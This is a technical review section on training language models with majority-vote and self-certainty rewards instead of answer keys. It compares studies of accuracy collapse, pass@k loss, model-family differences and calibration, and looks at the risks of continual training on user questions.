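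Pass@16 measures the outcome but doesn't explain it. To see whether training removes the samples that could correct a wrong vote, Zhou and colleagues looked at problems with a wrong majority answer and measured the share that still had at least one correct sample. This share fell from 46.6% to 34.4% over 180 steps of training Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500.

The share can also fall for a good reason. When a correct minority grows into a majority, the problem leaves the group, and the problems that remain are more often those with no correct sample at all. Zhou and colleagues' other figures suggest that this is mostly what happened. Over the same 180 steps, pass@16 on MATH-500 barely moved, from 88.3% to 88.0%. If both measures used the same number of samples, the 500 problems divide up roughly as follows:

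| | Step 0 | Step 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct majority | 390 | 409 |
| Wrong majority, some correct samples | 51 | 31 |
| No correct samples | 59 | 60 |

The middle row shrank by about 20 problems, and the number with a correct majority grew by about 19. These are net changes, so problems may have moved in both directions, but they do not show correct answers disappearing by step 180. Pass@16 for this kind of training is lower in the main results, at 83.2%, so either the loss came later or the two measurements differ.

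In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) used majority voting to train three models on the same MATH-500 problems used to test them, going through the set 30 times. For each problem, they compared the share of correct samples at the first three checkpoints with the share at the last five. A problem counted as *degraded* if the share started at 50% or more and fell by over 20 percentage points. It counted as *learned* if the share started below 15% and ended at 50% or more.

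| Model | Degraded | Learned | Pass@1, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9% → 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2% → 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9% → 89.1% |

These definitions make losses easier to record than gains. A problem that goes from 90% to 65% correct can count as degraded even though its majority answer is still right, while one that goes from 20% to 90% does not count as learned because it started above 15%. As a result, only 0.4% of problems counted as learned for Qwen3-4B, even though its pass@1 rose by 36 points.

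Lin and colleagues say that the damage to Llama is invisible in its pass@1, which rose by 8 points even though the model got worse on more than half of the problems. This is possible in principle because pass@1 is averaged over all problems. If 54% of problems each lost 21 points, the average would fall by about 11 points, but large gains on the other 46% could more than make up for it.

However, the paper's figures rule out that explanation for Llama. Its accuracy on degraded problems fell by 63 points on average, and most of the remaining problems were ones it rarely solved before or after training. Adding up the categories gives a final accuracy of at most about 31%, far below the reported 52.1%. The figures would be consistent if the reported pass@1 came from an earlier checkpoint, before most of the losses. Accuracy would then have risen and later fallen, and a test at the end of training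 would have shown the decline.

The tracking also shows that, on the MATH-500 problems Llama ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes but almost none by the final third of training. The share of samples with the correct answer fell from 41.1% while the votes were still changing to 3.3% after they settled. So on many of these problems, the correct answer led at first and lost its lead later. Some decline was bound to appear because the researchers selected the problems by how they ended. The number of problems Llama lost and how rarely they recovered are therefore more informative.

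A model can also stop producing correct answers that were never in the majority. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on AIME 2025, where almost all its majority answers were wrong from the start. Agreement among its samples rose towards 100% as its accuracy fell to zero.

### Why other experiments found corrections

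Wilson and colleagues found the opposite pattern. After training, wrong majority answers on hard MATH-500 problems became correct about three times as often as resampling alone would explain. But the counts are small (13 changes in 66 problems after training, and 4 in 55 with resampling alone), so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 8.

Several differences could explain the contrast with Lin and colleagues:

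- **Model.** Wilson and colleagues trained only Qwen3-4B-Base. The closest model in the other study, Qwen3-4B, had almost no degraded problems either.
- **Problems.** Wilson and colleagues tested on problems outside the training set, so the model never reinforced its own wrong votes on them. Lin and colleagues tested on the problems they trained on.
- **Length.** Wilson and colleagues counted the corrections after 20 steps, when the model had seen each training problem at most once. Thirty passes through MATH-500, at eight problems per step, take about 1,900 steps.
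- **Measure.** A problem whose correct answer grows from 20% of samples to 45% can gain a correct majority, but it would not count as learned.

The strongest disagreement therefore comes from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct after long training on the test problems, a combination that Wilson and colleagues did not try. Training Llama briefly on fresh problems would help separate the effect of the model from the effect of the training, but neither paper includes such a run.

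Zhou and colleagues' results show that training can lower pass@16 even on problems outside the training set. Training the 4B model on AIME 2024 lowered its pass@16 on AIME 2025 from 30.0% to 18.5%, while training it on MATH left that score almost unchanged, at 28.6%. Repeating a few hard problems may therefore do more damage than training on many varied ones, but the pattern is not consistent. On AIME 2024, training on MATH lowered the 4B model's pass@16 more than training on the much smaller MATH-500 did.

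The run on AIME 2024 also qualifies the earlier finding that small training sets protect a model from collapse. With only 30 training problems, the 4B model's pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 67.4% to 73.8%, so its general accuracy did not collapse, but its pass@16 fell on all five tests.

### Does an answer key prevent the loss?

Ground-truth training often has the same effect. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that it raises pass@1, but that the original model overtakes the trained one when both get enough samples. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites a count in which 0–1% of AIME 2024 and MATH-500 problems were solvable only by the trained model with up to 1,024 samples.

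The loss in accuracy may appear only at large sample counts, so a test with fewer samples can miss it. In *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), ground-truth training of Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and accuracy with 4 to 16 samples by about 4.8 points. With 64 samples per problem, the same training lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 63.3%.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Todd Zhou, 2026) argues that a model can lose correct answers, even though training rewards only correct ones, because training uses a small number of samples. The objective itself favors correct answers. With the update formula from earlier and β = 1, one full update raises a correct answer's probability from 5% to 12.5%. But a rare correct answer is missing from most groups of eight samples, and those groups give no training signal. Meanwhile, updates from other problems keep changing the shared parameters, and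 the rare answer can vanish before training has reinforced it.

This explanation predicts losses mainly on what Todd Zhou calls boundary problems, which the original model solves in fewer than 10% of samples but has a fair chance of solving at least once in 256. Easier problems supply enough correct samples to learn from, and the original model was already unlikely to solve harder ones. Training Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems produced this pattern in three repeated runs.

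Losing a solution method is less serious than losing the answer, because a problem still counts as solved if one working method survives. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated a model with two equally rewarded types of correct solution. In 92.4% of 900 runs, one type became so rare that a group of sampled solutions would contain fewer than one example of it on average. Only 2.6% of those runs recovered within the next 200 updates. But when the researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with ground truth, average pass@8 rose slightly, from 44.2% to 45.4% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 59.9% to 60.2% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, even though the models' responses had become more alike and used fewer distinct equations.

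Ground-truth training often lowers pass@k, but it can also enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. With up to 256 samples per problem, the trained model solved 96.3% of the test problems, compared with 85.7% for its starting model. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard training often fails to extend what a model can solve in mathematics, but argues that training with a suitable curriculum can.

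Even when ordinary training does not reduce coverage, it may leave some of that coverage unused. When Zhou and colleagues added the variety-preserving parts of their method, EVOL-RL, to ground-truth training of Qwen3-4B-Base, final pass@16 on AIME 2024 was 12.7 points higher than with standard GRPO.

### What voting adds to the problem

On a hard problem, one of eight samples might be correct while the other seven share the same wrong answer. Training with an answer key gives the correct sample an advantage of +2.65, whereas training on the majority vote gives it −2.65. Ground-truth training can miss a rare correct answer when groups are small, but voting penalizes that answer each time it is sampled and outvoted.

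Such votes are more common on harder problems. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. The cost shows up in results by Ye and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH with each kind of reward. For runs that later collapsed, they used the checkpoint that did best on a validation set. The last column divides the gain from voting by the gain from the answer key:

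| Test | Before training | Majority voting | Answer key | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.0% | 90.5% | 90.8% | 98% |
| MATH-500 | 49.2% | 71.0% | 75.1% | 84% |
| AMC | 22.4% | 38.7% | 46.5% | 67% |
| AIME 2024 | 4.4% | 11.3% | 18.3% | 49% |
| AIME 2025 | 1.7% | 4.2% | 11.3% | 26% |

Training with voting improved results on school problems almost as much as training with the answer key, but at most half as much on the two AIME exams. The other two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, also gained nearly as much from voting as from the answer key on GSM8K but much less on AIME 2024, where voting left the Qwen model slightly worse than before training. None of the models trained on AIME problems, so wrong votes on those problems cannot directly explain the smaller gains. A plausible reason is that training on the hardest problems helps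 most on AIME, and the vote is most often wrong on those problems.

These scores measure single samples. Wilson and colleagues' matched runs of Qwen3-4B-Base allow a direct comparison under repeated sampling. After ten steps, pass@64 on the hardest MATH-500 problems was 86.2% with voting and 85.5% with the answer key. This difference is smaller than that between repeated runs, so voting had reduced coverage no more than ground-truth training had. In Ye and colleagues' longer runs, however, the loss of distinct final answers described earlier occurred with voting but not with the answer key.

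## Which models and subjects are most affected?

Label-free training can help one model and ruin another, because how hard a problem is depends on the model. Models are most robust when their earlier training covered the subject heavily and when their chains of thought lead logically to their answers. Very small models do worst, and larger ones also struggle on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Models already tuned to follow instructions gain little from certainty rewards. Most of these findings rest on one or two models of each kind, nearly all from the Qwen and Llama families.

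### Qwen and Llama compared

In the broadest comparison, Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions, and two kinds of computer-generated puzzle that they call graph problems. Some of the models were from the Qwen2.5-Math series, whose pretraining (the initial training on a large body of text) included an extra trillion tokens of mathematics. For each model, the researchers kept only the problems that it solved in some but not all of 16 attempts.

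They began with correct answers but only eight training problems. The models differed most in how soon the reward on those eight problems levelled off, meaning that it reached 99% of its maximum:

| Training problems | Model | Steps until the reward levelled off | Gain on new problems by then, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 (MATH-500) |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 (MATH-500) |
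| Science | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | 14.5 (SCP-Hard) |
| Science | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61 | 1.8 (SCP-Hard) |
| Graph | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | 19.8 (Largest Island) |
| Graph | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29 | 1.8 (Largest Island) |

Llama learned the training problems faster than Qwen but usually improved less on new ones, which Rahman and colleagues interpret as memorisation. On the other graph puzzle, Quantum Lock, Llama gained slightly more than Qwen. The Llama models were instruction-tuned because Llama's base models did not follow the answer format reliably enough to train. The Qwen models were not instruction-tuned, so some of their larger gains may come from learning the format.

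A comparison within the Qwen family avoids this problem. After training on eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 10.5 points on the science test SCP-Hard, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 7.0. Its reward also took longer to level off (302 steps compared with 170).

The researchers corrupted the answer key for a chosen share of 2,048 problems, replacing each correct answer with the wrong answer that the model gave most often in 96 attempts, as a mistaken vote would. With up to 30% of the answers wrong, most models did about as well as with a clean key. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science even at 70%, but got worse on graph problems at 50% and above. Llama got worse on mathematics and science at 50% and above. Its training reward on mathematics rose almost equally fast however many answers were wrong, so it learned wrong answers about as easily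 as right ones.

In the final experiment, the models trained on 1,024 problems without an answer key. Under majority voting, only the mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved, on both mathematics and science. The others failed, some after a temporary rise. They included Qwen2.5-3B, which ended up answering 0 to science questions. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Even Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed on mathematics after about 200 steps, or roughly 12 passes through the problems.

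Wrong labels alone are unlikely to explain the failures on science. Qwen models were robust to an answer key that was 70% wrong, yet Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B both collapsed on science when voting supplied the labels. Voted labels change with the model during training and can drift towards the same answer for every question, whereas a corrupted key stays fixed.

Other experiments limit how far these results generalise. Models specialised in mathematics can still collapse, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did when Shafayat et al. trained it on DAPO. Self-certainty does not always fail quickly. It was among the slowest rewards to degrade when He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but they tuned the settings for each reward and compared the rewards over a single pass through the data.

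### Varied chains that do not support their answers

A loss of variety does not seem to explain these failures. On the training problems, Rahman and colleagues found that Llama, one of the failing models, produced more varied solutions than Qwen, even after Llama's reward had levelled off. They measured this during the eight-problem mathematics runs with correct answers, not during label-free training.

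For each of eight problems, they drew 16 responses and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge whether pairs of responses used different strategies. If the responses fall into *K* groups and a share $p_i$ of them is in group *i*, the diversity score is

$$\text{diversity}=\frac{e^{H}-1}{K-1},\qquad H=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\log p_i$$

and a single group scores 0. Dividing by *K* − 1 makes this a measure of how evenly the responses are spread, more than of how many strategies there are. Sixteen responses split equally between two strategies get the maximum score of 1. If 13 responses use one strategy and the other three each use a different one, the score is only 0.33, although the model has found four strategies. A higher score for Llama therefore does not prove that it knew more ways to solve a problem.

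Llama's advantage also depended on the problems. Its responses were much less diverse on MATH-500, which it had not trained on, than on its training problems. Late in training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had the most varied correct responses on MATH-500.

Rahman and colleagues propose that the failing models lack *faithfulness*. They call a response faithful if its chain of thought gives enough grounds for the final answer and does not contradict it, even if the answer is wrong. For 12 × 15, a response that reaches 170 in its chain of thought and answers 170 is faithful but wrong. If the chain reaches 170 but the final answer is 180, the response is right but unfaithful. Rewarding the second response teaches the model to answer 180 to this problem but does little to help it solve others.

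OpenAI's o3 scored each response as 1 (the chain supports the answer), ½ (the chain leads towards the answer but has major gaps) or 0 (the chain does not support the answer). *Faithful diversity* is the diversity score computed only over responses that scored 1.

On mathematics, far fewer of Llama's correct responses were faithful, and its advantage in diversity disappeared when the unfaithful ones were excluded. On science, nearly all the models' correct responses were faithful, and on graph problems Llama and Qwen2.5-Math had similar shares of faithful responses among their correct ones. Faithfulness alone distinguished the models only on mathematics, but faithful diversity was highest for the best-generalising model in all three subjects.

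This result weakens the view that variety by itself protects a model, but it does not make variety irrelevant, because the measure that best tracked success counts variety only among chains that justify their answers. The result also does not explain the losses in pass@16 under majority voting. Those losses appear when a model is compared with its earlier version, whereas Rahman and colleagues compared different models.

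The faithfulness scores are somewhat uncertain because an AI judge, o3, assigned them. On a sample of 16 responses, o3's scores agreed substantially with those of two other AI judges (Cohen's kappa was 0.75 and 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). All 16 came from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so the check does not show how reliably o3 scored Llama's chains, on which the argument depends. A small human check found fair agreement.

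### Preparing Llama to learn from votes

Rahman and colleagues tested whether earlier training causes the difference by varying that training in Llama-3.2-3B-Base. They gave one copy further pretraining on about 52 billion tokens of mathematics and left another unchanged. They then fine-tuned each version in two ways on the same 43,500 problems, using either long reasoning traces that ended in correct answers or only the finished solutions. Finally, they trained all four resulting models with reinforcement learning on mathematics, using eight problems, an answer key that was 70% wrong, or majority votes.

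| Preparation | Eight problems | 70% wrong answers | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished solutions only | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Extra mathematics, then finished solutions | No gain | Modest gain | No gain |
| Reasoning traces | Modest gain | No gain | Modest gain |
| Extra mathematics, then reasoning traces | Largest gain | Largest gain | Largest gain |

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, included for comparison, stayed flat or got worse in all three settings. Llama therefore needed training on reasoning traces to learn from votes, and the extra mathematics amplified the effect of that training. The traces also made the models' responses more faithful and made the reward level off later.

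The experiment is good evidence that a model's preparation matters more than its family. It is weaker evidence that faithfulness itself is the cause, because training on the traces could also have taught Llama to write longer solutions, explore alternatives or solve more problems. The finished solutions already included explanations, such as the paper's example of a limit calculation in five steps, so the traces added the exploratory thinking that came before them.

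The preparation also relied on reference answers, since the researchers kept only traces that ended in a correct answer. A developer could prepare a model where answers are available and then continue training without them elsewhere, but the process as a whole would still need labels. The researchers did not test whether the preparation prevents collapse under self-certainty.

He et al. found a similar pattern when they trained 11 models on DAPO with majority voting. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B remained stable, as did DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on 800,000 reasoning samples. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of rewards that matched the answer key fell almost to zero by step 200. All the Llama models eventually collapsed, but those with additional prior training took longer. The base model failed by step 40, followed by the mathematics-specialised, fine-tuned and instruction-tuned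 versions in that order.

### How much of Qwen's advantage is memory?

Training on meaningless rewards can raise Qwen models' scores on some tests. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, cites an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama models improved little or got worse.

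One explanation is that Qwen saw the test problems during pretraining. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for only 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the random-reward experiment and found that much of the gain only brought Qwen up to the accuracy it already had when prompted without a chat template. Even rewarding incorrect majority answers raised Qwen's score.

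*Checking the Checkers* describes two competing explanations. The training algorithm may amplify Qwen's tendency to reason in computer code, or the gains may reflect a strong starting model, since some models outside the Qwen family also improved. Under either explanation, a higher MATH-500 score is weak evidence that a Qwen model has learned from its own votes. The random-reward gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer exam. Rahman and colleagues' results on science questions and with Llama are harder to attribute to memorized test problems.

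### When a model is too small

Majority voting needs a model that is right often enough for correct answers to win. Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes with the same setup. Their accuracy on MATH-500, in percent, was:

| Parameters | Before training | Answer key | Self-certainty | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
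| 0.5 billion | 23.4 | 33.8 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.8 | 57.4 | 47.0 | 53.6 |
| 3 billion | 54.2 | 64.4 | 59.6 | 63.8 |
| 7 billion | 58.2 | 73.8 | 72.2 | 73.6 |

Training with voting wiped out the smallest model's accuracy, even though training with an answer key raised it by 10 points. Early in training, the model's groups of eight responses often contained no correct answer, so the vote rewarded wrong ones. On GPQA, the four-option science test, voting lowered its score from 28.8% to 7.6%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. This suggests that the model often failed to choose an option.

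A low starting score does not necessarily mean that a model is too weak. The 1.5-billion-parameter model began at 3.8% on MATH-500 but reached 53.6% with voting. It already solved 55.3% of the school problems in GSM8K, so its low MATH-500 score was probably due more to trouble with the answer format than to trouble with mathematics.

Self-certainty lowered accuracy on GSM8K more than one would expect from the MATH-500 scores. Accuracy fell at all four model sizes, from 26.4% to 0.7% for the smallest model, from 73.3% to 26.6% for the 3-billion-parameter model, and by about 3 points for the largest.

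Problem difficulty matters as well as model size. When Roy and colleagues trained the smallest model on progressively harder sets of problems, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell, and nearly collapsed once the set included the fourth of five difficulty levels. Curriculum methods start with easy problems for this reason. A larger model can fail in the same way on a hard enough exam, as Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct did on AIME 2025 in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*.

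Among models large enough to learn from votes, larger ones are not always more stable. He and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B-Base lasted much longer before collapsing than Qwen3-4B-Base, and that a 3-billion-parameter OctoThinker model (a Llama with extra mathematics training) outlasted the 8-billion version by about 40 steps. They suggest that larger models fit wrong votes more readily. These results are compatible with Roy and colleagues', because a larger model can reach a higher accuracy and still collapse sooner. But two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend.

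### Base and instruction-tuned models

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and its instruction-tuned version with certainty rewards. With self-certainty, their accuracy in percent was:

| Step | MATH-500, base | MATH-500, instruction-tuned | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4 | 63.6 | 64.9 | 86.0 |
| 20 | 58.3 | 62.1 | 77.8 | 82.1 |
| 80 | 45.4 | 49.6 | 67.0 | 74.5 |

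The base model improved and then declined, while the instruction-tuned model only declined but scored higher at every stage. Each model lost 13 or 14 points on MATH-500 and 11 or 12 on GSM8K between its best score and step 80, so the main difference was the base model's early rise. On MATH-500, that rise came from better formatting, where an instruction-tuned model has little to gain because it already follows the format.

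The finding covers only one instruction-tuned model and only certainty rewards. When Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with majority voting, it gained almost 4 points on MATH-500, but they tested it on the same problems they had trained it on.

Base models with strong mathematical pretraining may improve for longer. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 53.2% to 67.0% over 80 steps of self-certainty training and was still rising when training ended. Rahman and colleagues trained the same model with the same reward and saw it collapse after about 200 steps, so Zhang and colleagues may have stopped too early to see the decline.

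### Why high entropy brings early gains and early collapse

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between base and instruction-tuned models to entropy. They blended the parameters of the two Qwen versions in different proportions and trained each blend with self-certainty. Models whose initial entropy was 0.489 or higher improved clearly, and those at 0.436 or lower improved little or not at all. Blending also changes how well a model follows instructions, so the experiment does not prove that entropy itself causes the difference.

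He and colleagues seem to contradict this. In both the Qwen and Llama families, the base model started with higher entropy than its fine-tuned counterpart but collapsed sooner under majority voting.

The conflict largely disappears once early gains and later stability are separated. High entropy leaves room for sharpening, but it does not reveal whether the preferred answers are right. Suppose every problem has two possible answers, and training makes a model always give the one it prefers:

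| Share of samples with the preferred answer | Problems on which that answer is right | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 58% | 90% |
| 60% | 40% | 48% | 40% |
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 90% |

The first two models are equally uncertain, but one gains 32 points and the other loses 8. The third is more confident and gains only 4 because it was already close to its limit. More generally, Yang and colleagues state that the model must already give good solutions a useful amount of probability, and that its confidence must correlate with correctness.

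The uncertainty that leaves room for early gains may also make collapse more likely. In Ding's theory, a push shared by all problems grows while a model is inside the unstable window. A model at 60% is inside that window, while one at 95% is outside it.

Even so, a model can be uncertain without collapsing. In He and colleagues' two stable Qwen models, only 30% to 60% of samples agreed with the majority throughout training. He and colleagues conclude that entropy alone cannot predict how well a model will train. They propose measuring when the model collapses instead, and call this measure Model Collapse Step.

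### Programming

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was stable under majority voting on mathematics but did badly on programming with certainty rewards. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* tested four such rewards by training the model on 6,753 programming problems. With token-level entropy as the reward, accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps, slightly above the 15.4% that training with program tests reached at step 100. Accuracy then stalled or declined under all four rewards, and with self-certainty it had fallen to 9.3% by step 200.

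Responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by step 100, compared with about 5,300 when program tests supplied the reward. The shortened responses also became more repetitive. All four rewards average over tokens, which had led some models to pad their answers on mathematics, so the reward formula evidently does not determine whether responses grow or shrink. That may depend on how long and uncertain the model's reasoning chains were before training.

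The researchers did not try majority voting, because two correct programs can look quite different and comparing their behavior requires running them. The collapsed runs therefore differ from the stable mathematics runs in both subject and reward, and either could explain the collapse. The damage also spread to mathematics. Between steps 80 and 105, the model trained to widen the gap between its two most likely tokens saw its AIME 2024 score fall from 76.7% to 60.0%, even with 32 attempts per problem.

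## What can go wrong when a deployed model trains on the questions it receives?

A model that keeps training on its users' questions can become more consistent and more confident in wrong answers, and without an answer key its developer may not notice. In experiments, majority-vote training on a small, fixed set of mathematics problems usually raises accuracy. Users' questions are harder to learn from because they keep arriving, cover many subjects and sometimes come from people who mean harm. When researchers trained five models on a mathematics test mixed with ordinary instructions, all five became more willing to comply with harmful requests. Almost all the evidence comes from benchmarks, so little is known about live systems.

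### Training before release and training in use

A developer can train a model without labels and then release it with fixed parameters. The narrower answers, shorter chains of thought and collapse described so far can affect such a model, but the developer can test for them beforehand. Shafayat and colleagues note that a small set of problems with known answers is enough to find when accuracy peaks. Any damage the tests miss, such as a lower pass@k on hard problems, stays in the model but does not grow after release.

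If a model keeps updating while in use, there is no final version to test, and a mistake it rewards can affect its later pseudo-labels. The closest evidence comes from experiments on test-time training, although most of them train a model repeatedly on one fixed test.

### Evidence that test-time training can be safe

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by majority vote on the 40 problems of a 2023 AMC exam, using all 40 at every step. The model's self-assigned reward and true accuracy both rose and then levelled off. It also improved on AIME 2024, which was not used in this training. Training on DAPO with the same batch size led to the usual rise and fall.

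Shafayat and colleagues found that training on the test questions raised majority-vote accuracy on them. Sharpening the model's answers to each question separately cannot do that, so some of the benefit must have passed from one question to another. *CG-TTRL* (2025) trained models small enough to run on a user's own device on either MATH-500 or AMC problems, then tested them on those problems and other sets. Training with majority voting raised one DeepSeek-R1-Distill model's average accuracy from 37.2% to 56.8%, though the average includes questions it had trained on.

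The widest comparison is in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, which trained five instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on each of six tests. It reports accuracy at the end of training instead of the best accuracy along the way, because a deployed system would not know when to stop. The 30 runs with each reward ended as follows:

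| Reward | Accuracy rose | Accuracy fell | Collapsed before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 23 | 4 | 3 |
| Negative token-level entropy | 7 | 12 | 11 |

With voting, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct improved on all six tests. All the failures were in the other three models. Two of them collapsed on AIME 2025, a test of only 30 problems on which they had started with less than 1% accuracy. A small training set therefore doesn't prevent collapse when nearly every vote is wrong. Three more failures were on the largest set, 1,351 mathematics questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, where Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 39.5% to 10.9%.

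Here, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 40.3% to 57.4% on MATH-500 after 40 passes, whereas Lin and colleagues found that the same model got worse on over half of the problems. The number of updates may explain the difference. With 32 problems per step, 40 passes take about 625 steps, about a third as many as in Lin and colleagues' run. Voting on mathematics thus looks fairly safe for a capable model and a limited number of updates, but the entropy reward does not.

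### Why a stream of questions differs from a fixed test

Small training sets kept He and colleagues' model from collapsing, but a deployed model's training set keeps growing as questions arrive. A service that receives 1,000 different questions a day would pass 512, the size at which their model always collapsed, within a day. The comparison is loose because their model trained on each of the 512 problems about 37 times, while a live model might train on each question only once.

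In the experiments, the model trains on a question before answering it. A live system that does the same makes the user wait for the training. If it answers first, the training can only help later users, and only if their questions are similar enough.

As the questions change, answering them may also require knowledge that the model does not have. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) turned standard tests into sequences in which new subjects appear and facts change. Online reinforcement learning adapted best to the changed facts but was sensitive to noisy rewards. A majority vote over the model's own answers is a noisy reward and cannot supply a new fact. If a country's prime minister has changed since the model's original training, most samples may name the previous one, and voting would reinforce the outdated answer.

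Unfamiliar questions also tend to produce scattered answers, which can give a few samples a large influence on training. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out that GRPO gives samples with the most common answer a larger advantage when fewer samples share that answer. Training can therefore reinforce an answer with two votes out of eight more strongly than one with seven, although the evidence for it is much weaker.

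*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes classifiers as prone to collapse when they adapt to a stream of inputs that keeps changing or cycles through the same domains. Resetting the model can stop the decline but also discards useful learning.

For language models, Dorovatas, Kalaj and Aljundi (2026), in *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories*, call the streaming setting "largely unexplored and unsolved". Their method leaves the main model unchanged. For each question, majority-vote training adjusts a short sequence of vectors placed before the prompt, and the system stores these vectors to reuse on similar questions. Some stored vectors turned correct answers into wrong ones, so the system also answers without them, and a verifier chooses if the two answers differ. Because the updates stay separate, the method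 doesn't show what happens when thousands of them accumulate in one model.

### Wrong answers with high confidence

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. One simple measure of confidence is the share of samples that agree. Suppose a model's majority answer is right on 70 questions out of 100, and training makes the samples agree without changing any majority:

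| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the 70 questions with a right majority | 80% | 99% |
| Agreement on the 30 questions with a wrong majority | 45% | 99% |
| Average agreement | 70% | 99% |
| Majority accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Pass@1 | 62% | 69% |

Before training, 20% of the samples on the 30 harder questions are correct. A user who accepted an answer only when at least 60% of samples agreed would accept the 70 right answers and reject the 30 wrong ones. After training, the same user would accept all 100. Single answers have become more accurate, but the user can no longer use agreement to detect the wrong ones.

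No published study seems to have directly measured calibration after label-free training. The closest studies use answer keys. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that GRPO raised accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning but left the model overconfident. Supervised fine-tuning gave much better calibration, even on unfamiliar kinds of data. According to the paper, the starting model's samples did not cover a wide range of confidence levels, so GRPO had few cautious samples to reinforce.

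In practice, training tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer responses, but the training objective does not require this, because spreading probability over several correct responses earns the same reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) therefore overstates the case when it argues that overconfidence follows from the objective itself because any optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct response.

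Label-free training could plausibly make calibration worse, because it can reward confident wrong answers that an answer key would penalise.

### When repeated sampling stops helping

Users can often catch a model's mistakes by asking several times and taking the most common answer. This works if the samples make different mistakes. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* separates two reasons why a vote can be wrong. Either the model favours the right answer but an unlucky set of samples does not, or the model itself favours a wrong answer. With two possible answers, *m* samples and a probability ρ of the right one, the chance that the vote differs from the model's preferred answer is at most

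$$e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2}$$

More samples therefore remove bad luck but make a wrong preference win more reliably. The exact chances that the vote is right are about:

| Samples in the vote | Right answer has probability 0.6 | Right answer has probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 65 | 95% | 5% |

Sharpening has a similar effect on single samples. Once training has raised the probability of the model's preferred answer to nearly 100%, asking the model 65 times gives the same result as asking it once.

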